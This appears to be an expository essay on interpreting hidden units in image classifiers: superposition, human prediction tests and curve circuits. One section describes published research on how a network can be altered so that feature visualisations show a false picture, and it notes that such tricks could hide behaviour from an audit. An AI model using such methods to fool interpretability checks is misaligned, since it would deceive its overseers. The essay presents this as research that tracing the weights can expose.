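Together, these results remove much of the doubt about axes, because a unit is usually a better place to look for a describable feature than a random mixture is. But the rotation test compares units only with random directions, so other, carefully chosen directions may be better still. Bau went further in an interview with MIT News. *Peering into neural networks* (Hardesty, 2017) reports that he saw the 80% drop as a hint that networks come close to having a "grandmother neuron", a single cell for a single concept. The experiment can't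 support that much, since several channels often detect the same concept and many match none.

### Why training might favour the units

The usual explanation, which the LessWrong critic came to accept, is that the rectifier acts on each unit separately and so gives the units a preferred basis. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes this explanation as anecdotal among researchers and offers a more formal argument for it.

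The strength of the preference can also depend on how the network is trained. Bau and colleagues trained an AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations during training. It was slightly more accurate than the AlexNet without it (50.5% against 50.0%) but had significantly fewer detectors, so a network's accuracy is a poor guide to how readable its individual units are. Bau and colleagues guess that the rescaling makes it easier for the axes to rotate during training.

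### Do retrained networks learn the same features?

If a feature helps to recognise dogs, a network retrained from a different random start should learn it again. A feature that disappears may have been an accident. Two results already mentioned give some evidence that features recur. Krizhevsky's network separated coloured from colourless filters in every run, and a second network gave most of Nguyen and colleagues' patterned fooling images the same label as the first.

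To compare the hidden units of two networks directly, one runs the same photographs through both and looks for pairs of units whose activations rise and fall together. Units can't be matched by number because their order is arbitrary. For example, a unit in one network might give (5, 4, 0, 1) on four photographs and a unit in the other (10, 8, 0, 2). Correlation ignores differences of scale, so theirs is 1, the highest possible. Across 50,000 photographs, two unrelated units would typically have a correlation of only about 0.004, so even the best of several hundred chance matches would be weak.

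In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues compared networks in this way and found that only some features recur reliably across them. They also found small groups of units that cover the same set of directions in each network but divide it up differently. The individual units in such a group are partly arbitrary but the group is not, which puts this result between the two sides of the argument about axes.

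Bau and colleagues retrained their AlexNet three times from new random weights and found similar numbers of detectors each time. The amount of describable content is therefore stable across retraining, but the three networks could have detectors for different things.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues also took a network trained on ImageNet's objects and continued training it on photographs of places. Of the 256 channels in its last convolutional layer, 139 kept the same concept. Among the 117 that changed, a channel for white dogs became one for waterfalls, and two other dog channels began to detect horses and cows. In 109 of the 117, the old and new concepts had something in common, most often shape or texture. "White dog" may have been too specific a name for a channel that responded partly to a white, textured mass.

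How far different networks learn the same features probably depends on the layer and the task. Olah and others have argued since 2020 that certain features are universal, meaning that networks trained on similar tasks will all develop them. In pictures generated by Ramtoula and colleagues, all five trained networks usually showed simple patterns in their early layers, but their later layers differed. Late units in CLIP seemed to respond to recognisable things, while those in SAM, which is trained to outline the regions of an image, seemed more sensitive to particular textures.

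Two networks can have matching units even if neither has been trained. For example, both could contain a unit that prefers red patches, and those units would be correlated. Matches are most convincing as evidence of learning when pairs of trained networks match much more closely than pairs of untrained ones.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

The controls suggest that units are more meaningful than random mixtures of units, but many units have no single theme. GoogLeNet, for example, has a polysemantic unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars, and nobody has found a natural category that contains all three. Such a unit could be noise, or it could result from superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions.

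Suppose that a layer has two units, considered before the rectifier, and must represent three features. It can place their directions 120 degrees apart:

- cat: (0.5, 0.87)
- car: (0.5, −0.87)
- printed text: (−1, 0)

The first unit now gives 0.5 for both a cat and a car, so it is polysemantic. Later layers can still distinguish the two by reading along the directions instead of the units. Reading a feature means multiplying each activation by the matching component of the feature's direction and adding the products. Each direction gives 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the others, so a photograph containing only a cat gives 1 for the cat and −0.5 for each of the other two features. A rectifier then sets the negative values to zero.

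The trouble comes when features occur together:

| Features present | Activations | Cat reading | Car reading | Text reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0.5, 0.87) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cat and car | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two features are present, each reading is half what it should be, and when all three are present, the layer's activations are the same as for an image with none of them. Superposition is therefore useful mainly when features are rare. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of photographs, only about 1% of the photographs with at least one feature have more than one.

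A polysemantic unit doesn't prove superposition. A layer with two features and two units can have polysemantic units if its features lie at an angle to the axes, and units in an untrained network can respond to several things by accident. Some evidence does fit the idea that features share units because a layer has too few. Bau and colleagues increased the number of channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 and, after some other changes to the design, found many more detectors at nearly the same accuracy. Increasing the number to 1,024 or 2,048 added few more, perhaps because the task requires only a limited number of concepts.

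### Searching for better directions

If features have their own directions, one needs a way to find them. A sparse autoencoder looks for a collection of directions dₖ such that a few of them can rebuild each list of activations h. A common version minimises

|h − Σ zₖdₖ|² + λ Σ |zₖ|,

where zₖ is how strongly feature k is present and λ sets the penalty on using many features at once. This is nearly the same trade-off that Olshausen and Field used to find edges, but with activations in place of pixels. For the example with cats, cars and text, a good solution would have three directions even though there are only two units.

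In 2024 Liv Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) and found features that looking only at single units would have missed. Some of these features had clearer themes than the polysemantic units they were split from. Others were curve detectors that filled gaps in the set already known from single units.

The best direct comparison with human judges is *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024), which reports three experiments with 481 participants and two networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. The researchers used a method related to sparse autoencoders that allows no negative numbers, because activations after a rectifier are never negative. For each of 80 units in a network, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most, extracted ten directions from the layer's activations, and kept the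 direction that was most often the strongest.

Participants saw nine photographs that strongly excited a unit or direction, then chose which of two new photographs belonged with them. They did this more reliably for the extracted directions than for single units, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. Colin and colleagues also required the directions to affect the network's decisions, so attractive photographs alone weren't enough for a direction to qualify.

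The comparison between the two networks depended on which kind of direction the participants saw. ResNet50 proved easier to interpret than VGG16, but only with extracted directions. Colin and colleagues explain this by how widely each direction d is spread over a layer's p units, which they measure as

(√p − |d|₁/|d|₂) / (√p − 1),

where |d|₁ is the sum of the entries and |d|₂ is the length of the list. With four units, this is 1 for (1, 0, 0, 0), which lies along one unit, and 0 for (1, 1, 1, 1), which uses all of them equally. ResNet50's directions were more spread out. Colin and colleagues take this as a sign of greater superposition, though a simple rotation of the layer would have a similar effect. Either way, judging ResNet50 by its single units makes it look less orderly than it is.

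The results of Heap and colleagues are a reason for caution here too. A method that searches for coherent directions will tend to find some, so coherence alone doesn't show that training produced them. Anyone who reports features from a sparse autoencoder should also run the same method on an untrained copy of the network.

### Freiesleben's objections

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), the philosopher Timo Freiesleben argues against reading concepts into single units. He holds that part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present, and if removing or altering it removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. He thinks the evidence that single units meet either condition is weak.

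Freiesleben objects that generated images vary with the random start and the exact target, and that viewers are biased towards finding human concepts in them. He finds network dissection more systematic but criticises its results. Even the best example units had an IoU of only about 0.3, and a channel needed just 0.04 to count as a detector. He reports that only a small fraction of ResNet's channels passed this threshold, and that they covered about a quarter of the concepts. He also notes that up to 37 channels detected aeroplanes, which does not suggest that each concept has its own unit.

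The low scores are a weaker objection than they seem, because the IoU threshold of 0.04 is well above chance. A channel that marked 0.5% of pixels regardless of their content would have an average IoU of at most 0.005, an eighth of the threshold. Marking so few pixels also limits how high the score can go. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels and every pixel the channel marks lies inside it, the IoU is only 0.5/5 = 0.1. A low IoU can therefore mean that the channel marks only part of each object, such as a dog's face, rather than that it responds to the wrong things. Some chance matches are still likely, because each channel gets the best of 1,197 labels and some concepts appear in as few as ten images.

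His point about the 37 aeroplane channels is stronger, and together with the polysemantic units it shows that "one unit, one concept" fails as a general rule. But this gives little support to the noise hypothesis. Freiesleben accepts that networks probably learn some human concepts along with others that people don't use, but he disputes the claim that single units store them. Räz, another philosopher whose work he discusses, finds the same methods compelling but wants further methods to support them.

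The demand for a functional role is the most important part of Freiesleben's case, because photographs and IoU scores cannot meet it. He cites a follow-up experiment in which removing a single unit reduced accuracy on the affected class by about 8% on average and by 50% in one extreme case. From this he infers that removing all 37 aeroplane channels would probably do little harm. That doesn't follow, because if either of two channels is enough to recognise an aeroplane, removing one has no effect until the other is removed too. The only way to find out is to remove all the channels together.

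## Checking whether the pictures predict what a unit does

A picture of a hidden unit is an explanation only if someone who has seen it can predict how the unit will respond to new images. A viewer who decides that a channel detects dogs has made a prediction about every photograph they haven't seen yet. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) turns this idea into a measure called explanation utility:

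utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it).

The subtraction is needed because people can often guess the right answer without an explanation. If the noise hypothesis were true, every picture would have a utility of about zero, because nothing a person could see in an image would help them predict the activation.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, were apparently the first to test such predictions for hidden layers. They used channels from many layers of GoogLeNet, and each trial had three steps:

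1. The participant sees nine images that strongly excite a channel and nine that excite it very little. These reference images are either generated with the method from *Feature Visualization* or taken from ImageNet.
2. Two new photographs appear, one from near the top of the channel's range of activations and one from near the bottom.
3. The participant chooses the photograph that they think excites the channel more.

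Participants without reference images did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Ten participants were right in 82 ± 4% of trials with generated images and 92 ± 2% with photographs, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline. They also answered faster and more confidently with photographs.

If a person knows the answer in a fraction k of trials and guesses in the rest, their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. On that assumption, participants knew the answer in 64% of trials with generated images and 84% with photographs.

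In a second experiment, with 23 participants, accuracy was also higher with photographs than with generated images. With nine strong and nine weak reference images, it was 91% for photographs and 72% for generated images. With only one strong image, the format many publications use, it fell to 73% for photographs and 64% for generated images. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't.

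Borowski and colleagues also compared channels hand-picked for their clear pictures with channels chosen at random. Participants were slightly more accurate on the hand-picked channels, but the difference wasn't significant. With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, but it does show that people can also predict what ordinary channels do.

These scores are strong evidence against the noise hypothesis. They are weaker evidence that people understood what the channels detect, because the researchers took the two photographs from opposite ends of the range to get the best possible performance. The researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right answer.

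Another objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as reference images when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the aim is to explain how networks handle natural images. That is a good answer if the question is which pictures are more useful, but a participant can still choose correctly for the wrong reason. In the earlier example of birds' legs on a branch, a participant who chose the photograph with a branch would usually be right even if the channel responded only to the legs.

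### Choosing between two covered patches

The next experiment removed that shortcut by making both test images from the same photograph. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly excites a channel and covered a 90 × 90 pixel square with its average colour. They tried every position for the square and kept the versions with the highest and lowest activation. Participants had to choose the version that excited the channel more.

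Generated images ought to do well here, because their main advantage is supposed to be that they isolate causes. Five groups of 50 crowd workers each saw a different kind of reference image, and the two lead authors did the task in all five conditions:

| Reference images | Crowd workers | Lead authors |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 67 ± 4% | 69 ± 5% |
| Photographs | 67 ± 3% | 73 ± 3% |
| Five photographs and four generated images | 67 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% |
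| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66 ± 3% | 70 ± 4% |
| None | 60 ± 3% | 62 ± 3% |

The paper's abstract gives 68% for generated images. All four kinds of reference image helped, but none helped significantly more than any other. The generated images helped by only seven or eight percentage points.

Two simple rules that ignore the channel did nearly as well. Choosing the version that hid less of the main object was right 63% of the time, as was choosing the version whose covered patch had less contrast. A third rule, always preferring an uncovered centre, was right 49% of the time.

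Accuracy varied widely between channels, which the averages don't show. Participants did well on one channel with a fairly clear yellow-and-black feature, whichever kind of reference image they saw, but on most channels they scored close to chance or just above it. They also tended to do better when the two versions differed more in activation. Some of the low scores therefore reflect hard questions, since even someone with the right idea about a channel may struggle when covering either patch has a similar effect.

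The result applies to one method of generating images. MACO's images did help people with a similar task, but that study used output units, which have known labels, unlike hidden channels.

### Larger and newer networks

GoogLeNet dates from 2014, and better networks might have more readable units, because a larger layer could give each feature its own unit instead of storing several in superposition. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using the task of choosing between two photographs. They compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million ImageNet photographs, and others had first trained on 400 million images from the web.

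The researchers drew 84 units at random from each network and had 30 people judge each unit. With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% for all nine networks. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, the newest designs, did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. Generated images helped less than photographs for every network where the researchers tried them. Generated images helped more for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs were still far better.

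The 80% accuracy also depended on extreme test images. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the experiment with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. About 500 photographs in a collection of 50,000 activate the unit more than that, so a test image at this level still activated it strongly. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were generated images. A unit that was easy to predict on extreme images was not necessarily easy to predict on less extreme ones.

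A drop like this could happen if a unit's moderate activations had a different cause from its extreme ones, as in a polysemantic unit with separate peaks for cats and cars. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found only one, which tapered off smoothly. That doesn't rule out several causes, because activations for cats and cars can overlap and form one smooth peak.

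Zimmermann and colleagues treat 50% as the score expected from a random black box, but an untrained network might score higher. For example, anyone could choose the redder of two new photographs for the random filter that preferred red. None of the nine networks was untrained, so it is unclear how much of the 80% score comes from training.

The experiment also tested only single units. Newer networks may be more orderly than they appear when their units are examined one at a time, as Colin and colleagues found for ResNet50.

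### Tests without people

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about 25,000 dollars. They released their data, with over 130,000 responses, so that others could build automatic measures that agree with people. In their own first attempts, neither how concentrated a unit's activation was within an image nor how rarely the unit was active reliably predicted how well people understood it. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel proposed a way to measure interpretability at scale without human participants.

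Automatic prediction tests are already routine for language models. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which one model writes an explanation of a feature, a model uses the explanation to make predictions, and a program combines the scores. In OpenAI's 2023 version, GPT-4 simulates the feature's activations. EleutherAI's Delphi (2024) only predicts whether the feature is active in a given passage, and it costs about 150 times less.

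Automatic measures for images more often assess whether the pictures are clear. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) converts each unit's example images into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It uses these to compute how clear a common theme is, whether there are several themes, and how much different units overlap, and checks the measures against human judgements. Zhou and colleagues had four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and a Gemini model, rate their generated images. The people and both models rated the new images as having clearer themes than MACO's.

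Clarity is a much easier test to pass than prediction. Nine sharp pictures of beaks would score highly for clarity even if the unit responded to the sky behind the beaks.

### Exaggerated stimuli

Generated images may predict activations poorly because they are exaggerated stimuli, which excite a unit far more than any natural example does. Similarly, a caricature can be easier to recognise than a photograph, but it is a poor guide to a person's actual proportions.

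Bladon and Bent (2026) give a clear example using a model of the brain in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*. TRIBE v2 uses the hidden activations of a video network to predict how strongly each part of a person's cortex would respond in a brain scanner. Bladon and Bent generated still images to raise the predicted response of a chosen region while keeping the average response elsewhere low. One target was the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects.

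The images contained eyes, noses and mouths, although nobody had told the model that this region prefers faces and the method used no learned prior that could have supplied them. The predicted responses were:

| Image | Predicted response of the face region |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Generated image | 0.339 |

The region's predicted response to the generated image was about four times its predicted response to the photograph. The exact ratio is not very reliable, because there was only one photograph and zero on this scale means an average response, not an absence of activity. The ratio is 0.359 to 0.100, or about 3.6, when both responses are measured from the response to noise. Nobody tested these predictions by showing the images to a person in a scanner.

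A stronger response did not make an image easier to interpret. The run that produced the clearest face did not have the highest activation. When Bladon and Bent allowed colour, the predicted response rose only from 0.339 to 0.343, and the image gained fine, unnatural texture.

An exaggerated stimulus can therefore show the right subject but mislead viewers about the response to ordinary images. The eyes and noses are good evidence that the model connects this region with faces. But part of the response came from patterns that no photograph contains, and viewers can't easily pick those patterns out of the image.

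### A circuit that displays the wrong picture

If generated images differ so much from photographs, a network could treat the two differently. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) deliberately built such networks in *Don't trust your eyes*. They call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test images.

Their main example uses six units. Two already exist in the last layer of GoogLeNet: F, which responds to feathers, and D, which responds to doughnuts. The researchers add a classifier, E, that looks at the input and outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a generated image. They then add three more units:

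- B = max(0, D − kE)
- C = max(0, F + kE − k)
- A = B + C

Here k is a constant at least as large as any activation of D or F. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is max(0, D − k), which is zero, and C is F. Unit A therefore copies the feather unit. For a generated image, E is 0, so B is D and C is zero, and unit A copies the doughnut unit. With k = 10, some made-up activations show the routing:

| Input | E | D | F | B | C | A |
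|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of feathers | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a doughnut | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise at the start of activation maximisation | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Finished generated image | 0 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Activation maximisation starts from noise, which E classifies as artificial. Small changes to the pixels don't affect C, because its sum is far below zero, so the gradient comes only from the doughnut unit. The image becomes a doughnut while E still outputs 0, and unit A looks like a doughnut detector even though it does not respond to doughnuts in photographs.

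If we replace D with a filter as large as the whole image, the picture can be anything. A filter responds most to a copy of itself, so one with the Mona Lisa as its weights produces a picture of the Mona Lisa.

The trick depends on a classifier that can tell generated images from photographs, which is an easy task. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network on ImageNet photographs and on generated images from every stage of the process, and it classified 99.49% of unseen images correctly. When they gave every unit in GoogLeNet's last layer a false picture, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Turning off the random movements during image generation changed the pictures considerably, but the classifier still recognised them as generated.

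A second trick needs no classifier because it directly uses the exaggerated sums that generated images produce. It adds an extra response to a unit, with a constant so negative that the response stays at zero for every photograph. Suppose the relevant sum never exceeds 10 for photographs but reaches 50 for a generated image. An added term max(0, sum − 10) is 0 for every photograph and 40 for the generated image, so it can determine what the generated image shows. In one layer of a ResNet-50, this trick gave all 512 units nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy.

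Geirhos and colleagues report two later manipulations. Bareeva and colleagues (2024) manipulated generated pictures by fine-tuning, which means further training an existing network. Nanfack and colleagues (2024) changed a unit's top photographs without changing its generated picture. Showing photographs beside the generated picture therefore doesn't protect against someone determined to deceive.

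These experiments matter most for audits. A company that wanted to hide part of a network's behaviour from a regulator could supply a network with misleading pictures. The experiments give little evidence about whether the pictures of an honestly trained network are wrong, because there is no obvious reason why training would produce such a circuit. Geirhos and colleagues describe the experiments as a proof of concept and accept that a known trick would be easy to detect, though they expect new tricks to follow.

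### Different paths through an unaltered network

Geirhos and colleagues then looked for a similar separation in an ordinary GoogLeNet. They used the units for labels, because it is clear what these should respond to. If a generated image for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same hidden units as photographs of cats.

For each layer, they compared the activations for two images using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the units in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. They made three kinds of comparison: photographs with the same label, photographs with different labels, and generated images with photographs of the same label. They then rescaled the result:

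similarity = (r_generated − r_different) / (r_same − r_different).

The similarity is 1 if the network processes a generated image like another photograph of a cat, and 0 if the image has no more in common with cats than a photograph of a pizza does. For example, if the correlation with cat photographs is 0.34 for the generated image, 0.30 for the pizza photograph and 0.50 for another cat photograph, the similarity is (0.34 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30) = 0.2.

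The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. A reviewer asked whether any unusual image would score this low, so the researchers repeated the comparison with two more collections of photographs, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. In most layers, same-label photographs from these collections were still far more alike than generated images and ImageNet photographs were.

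This helps to explain why generated images are poor at predicting responses to photographs. But calling the result "different paths" slightly overstates it, because the measurement compares activations and doesn't trace which units caused the final response. The comparison also treats each position in a channel separately, so GoogLeNet's largest layer has 802,816 values (64 channels at 112 × 112 positions). A cat's eye on the left of an image and the same eye on the right excite the same channel at different positions, which lowers the correlation. Photographs tend to have one object near the centre, while generated images often repeat a pattern all over, so some of the difference may come from layout. Comparing whole channels would help to settle this.

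The experiment covered ten labels and one method of generating images. It didn't test pictures made for hidden units, where the path from the pixels is shorter. A good score also doesn't guarantee a correct picture. If a unit responds to grass and its picture shows a realistic cow on grass, the network will process the picture much like a photograph of a cow, and the picture will score well.

### What the extremes of a function reveal

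Geirhos and colleagues also ask when pictures of a unit are guaranteed to predict what it does. They assume that pixel values lie between 0 and 1, that activations are bounded, and that visualisation works perfectly, finding the images that excite a unit most and least and the activation for each. They then ask whether anyone can use these to predict the activation f(x) for every other image x.

Guessing the value halfway between a unit's highest and lowest activations is never wrong by more than half the range. By the theorem, no way of reading the pictures can guarantee a smaller error for an unrestricted unit. For any unit and any way of reading, there is another unit with the same two extreme images and activations for which the reading is wrong by at least half the range on some image. It doesn't help to know that the unit belongs to a trained neural network, that its function is piecewise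 linear, or that its activation only rises as the pixels get brighter.

The proof needs only one pixel. Consider two units:

f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) and f₂(x) = min(1, 2x).

Two units can have the same pictures if both give 0 for a black pixel and 1 for a white one. But for a mid-grey pixel, with brightness 0.5, the first unit might give 0 and the second 1. A prediction based only on the pictures would be the same for both units, so it would be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The pictures don't show whether a unit's response to grey is closer to the top or the bottom of its range.

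One can guarantee a correct prediction from the pictures for a unit whose activation never changes, and for one that is a straight-line function of a single pixel, since two points determine a line. The guarantee fails for linear functions of two pixels. For example, the units 3a − b and 2a − 2b + 1 both reach their maximum of 3 at (1, 0) and their minimum of −1 at (0, 1), but at (1, 1) they give 2 and 1. (The earlier picture of 3a − b recovered the exact weights because it used a penalty on large pixel values, and Geirhos and colleagues note that such regularisation can restore the guarantee for linear units.) If a unit's activation changes slowly enough from one image to the next, one can at least guarantee whether it is closer to its maximum or its minimum.

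The theorem is compatible with the 82% that Borowski and colleagues measured. It implies that a reading which works for one unit must fail for some other possible unit, but Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces units of the second kind. They also point out that the argument applies to top photographs, which people use fairly successfully. A small set of examples can never determine an unrestricted function, so the theorem is an objection to treating any such set as proof. The experiments are a better guide to how much the pictures help in practice.

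### Exploration and easier networks

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network and form hypotheses, but not to confirm them. They also recommend combining it with photographs and other methods. For example, if a picture suggests that a unit might respond to beaks, a researcher can test the unit on photographs of beaks.

Geirhos and colleagues also suggest building networks whose structure makes the pictures more reliable, for example by making the units more linear. They have some evidence for this, which they call preliminary. For 84 GoogLeNet units, they started from photographs, raised the activation step by step, and measured how sharply the gradient turned between the first steps. People had found the units with smaller turns easier to predict (rank correlation −0.36). A second measure of linearity, how far the whole sequence of images strayed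 from a straight line, showed almost no relation to how easy the units were to predict (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues leave it to future work to train a more linear network and test whether people can predict its units better.

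## Tracing a unit through the weights and altering it

A unit's incoming weights determine what it computes, whereas pictures only suggest what it responds to. If a channel detects curves, its incoming weights should combine simpler features into a curve, and changing those weights should alter the network's behaviour predictably. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call a group of features and the weights that connect them a circuit. They consider claims about circuits falsifiable because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing it.

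Knowing what the earlier channels respond to also makes deeper filters much easier to read. If channel 17 responds to horizontal lines, its slice of a 5 × 5 filter shows where a horizontal line excites or inhibits the later unit.

### Ten channels that respond to curves

The best-studied case is a family of ten channels in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet). They respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose them for *Curve Detectors* partly because curve detectors are only a modest step beyond edge filters, which almost everyone accepts. Curves are also easy to draw, and these channels are close enough to the input for researchers to trace every connection back to the pixels.

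The generated images for these channels always showed curves, even when the researchers added a term that rewarded variety among the images. To learn about ordinary activations, they focused on channel 379, which is active in about 11% of cases. Without seeing the activations, Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand as curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way or images without a curve. His labels matched different ranges of activation well.

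But strong activations are rare, and many of the weak ones came from images that he had not labelled as curves. The researchers therefore weighted each activation by its size as well as its frequency, so an activation of 500 that occurs 1% of the time counts as much as one of 50 that occurs 10% of the time. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the channel's output. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. They visualised which earlier units had excited the channel and found faint curves in many of the other images. I find that only partly convincing, because many of those earlier units detect lines and curves, so a picture made from them will tend to contain curves.

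Many of the photographs that activate channel 379 most strongly show clocks. To test whether it responds to curves or to clocks, the researchers drew artificial curves with different orientations and radii. Some of these drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference. Angles activated the channels less than curves did, and the response grew as the researchers rounded the corners.

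They also made tuning curves, which plot activation against orientation. When they rotated a photograph that excited one channel, that channel's activation gradually fell and the next channel's rose. Together, the channels cover the full circle of orientations, but with gaps. Some of these gaps contain "double curve" channels, which respond to two very different orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used a sparse autoencoder to split one of them into two single-curve features and a remaining double-curve feature. The double-curve feature weakened when she increased the penalty on using many features at once, which suggests that it was at least partly an artefact of the method.

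"Curve detector" is an incomplete description of these channels. They also respond slightly more strongly when there are short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb, and nobody has settled why. Barely visible changes in a drawn curve can shift their activation by several standard deviations.

### How lines combine into a curve

The calculation is the same as in the first layer, except that the weights multiply earlier activations instead of pixels. The curve detectors get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors. Olah and colleagues displayed the 5 × 5 weights between a simple curve detector and a later one with the same orientation. The positive weights formed a curve surrounded by negative or near-zero weights. The later unit therefore responds when short pieces of curve lie along a longer one. The weights from simple detectors for the opposite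 orientation were negative along the same path. The pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation from one curve detector to the next.

A made-up unit with only three positions shows why this works. Suppose that three earlier channels detect lines that rise, stay level or fall from left to right, and that the later unit has these weights:

| Earlier channel | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
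| Rising line | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Level line | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Falling line | −1 | 0 | 1 |

An arch rises on the left, is level in the middle and falls on the right, so the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Adding the constant b = −1 gives an activation of 2. A straight level line gives a sum of 1, a straight rising line gives 0, and a bowl (an upside-down arch) gives −1 + 1 − 1 = −1. None of these three sums is above zero after adding b, so the unit responds only to the arch.

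If someone had confused the rising and falling channels, they would have read the same weights as a bowl detector. Researchers can therefore use their labels for the earlier channels to predict what the later one detects, and wrong labels will usually lead to a wrong prediction. A similar test, working back from later units to earlier ones, supports the label "curve detector", because the later units that use the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces.

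### Weights written by hand

If people understand a circuit well enough, they should be able to build it without training. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built artificial curve detectors from scratch, using the ideas they had found in the learned weights. Olah's 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describes a small Python program that set about 50,000 weights for hundreds of units across five layers. The first layers detected edges, the next ones joined edges into lines and small curves, and the last one joined those into the full curve detectors.

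*Curve Circuits* compares the artificial and learned units on drawn curves and finds that they respond similarly across a range of radii and orientations. The artificial units are simpler, since they do not handle different colours and textures as the learned units do. Their responses show that the proposed method is sufficient to detect curves. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses the same method is that the learned weights match it.

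This evidence counts more heavily against the noise hypothesis than any picture, because a picture of one unit only has to resemble something. In a circuit, the descriptions of many units in several layers have to fit together by a rule that can be stated in a sentence, and ten orientations can be assigned to ten channels in 3,628,800 ways. The hand-written version is even harder to reconcile with the noise hypothesis, because the programmer had no access to a hidden code and used only geometry that people understand.

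However, generated images and weights are not fully independent evidence, because the procedure that makes the images works backwards through the weights. The two must therefore agree to some extent even in an untrained network. But nothing would make an untrained network's weights follow a short geometric rule, and I can't see how anyone could rebuild its units from a verbal description.

Tracing also helps expose deliberate deception. Geirhos and colleagues built a circuit that makes a unit display a false picture. It could fool someone who looked only at the picture, but anyone who followed the weights back would find a classifier attached to the unit that detects generated images.

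### Dog heads and cars

Higher layers also contain readable circuits. In one, Olah and colleagues found separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. The pathways run side by side through three layers and inhibit each other, and a later unit responds to heads facing either way. The weights also encode position, so a unit for a head and neck facing one way responds to a head only on the correct side of the neck. A much cruder network could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snouts.

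If the network uses this circuit, removing a right-facing unit should mainly affect how it classifies animals that face right. Olah reports that removing the right-facing head-and-neck detector did cause the network to misclassify these animals. This is more informative than a general fall in accuracy, because removing almost any useful unit could make a network worse.

The car detector is a channel in mixed4c, a layer somewhat past the middle of the network. It receives input from channels in the previous layer that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. Windows excite it at the top of its 5 × 5 filter and wheels at the bottom, so the weights match the layout of a car.

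In the next layer, the weights spread the car feature over several channels that mainly detect dogs, instead of keeping it in its own channel. Olah and colleagues take this as evidence of superposition, because the network first separates cars from dogs and then mixes them, presumably to save units.

The weights offer a better explanation of these units than the later layer alone: two clear features, one for dogs and one for cars, feed into the same unit. A researcher who saw only the later layer might have taken its units for noise, or looked in vain for something that dogs and cars have in common. The mixing makes the next step harder to trace, because each unit's outgoing weights carry information about both dogs and cars, and removing the unit would affect the network's response to both. Gorton describes such polysemantic units as a significant barrier to the original circuits project.

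### How much of the network people have traced

Olah estimated in 2020 that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. The team must therefore have understood fewer than 30% of the units in the remaining layers that well. He also said that nobody completely understood any non-trivial neural network.

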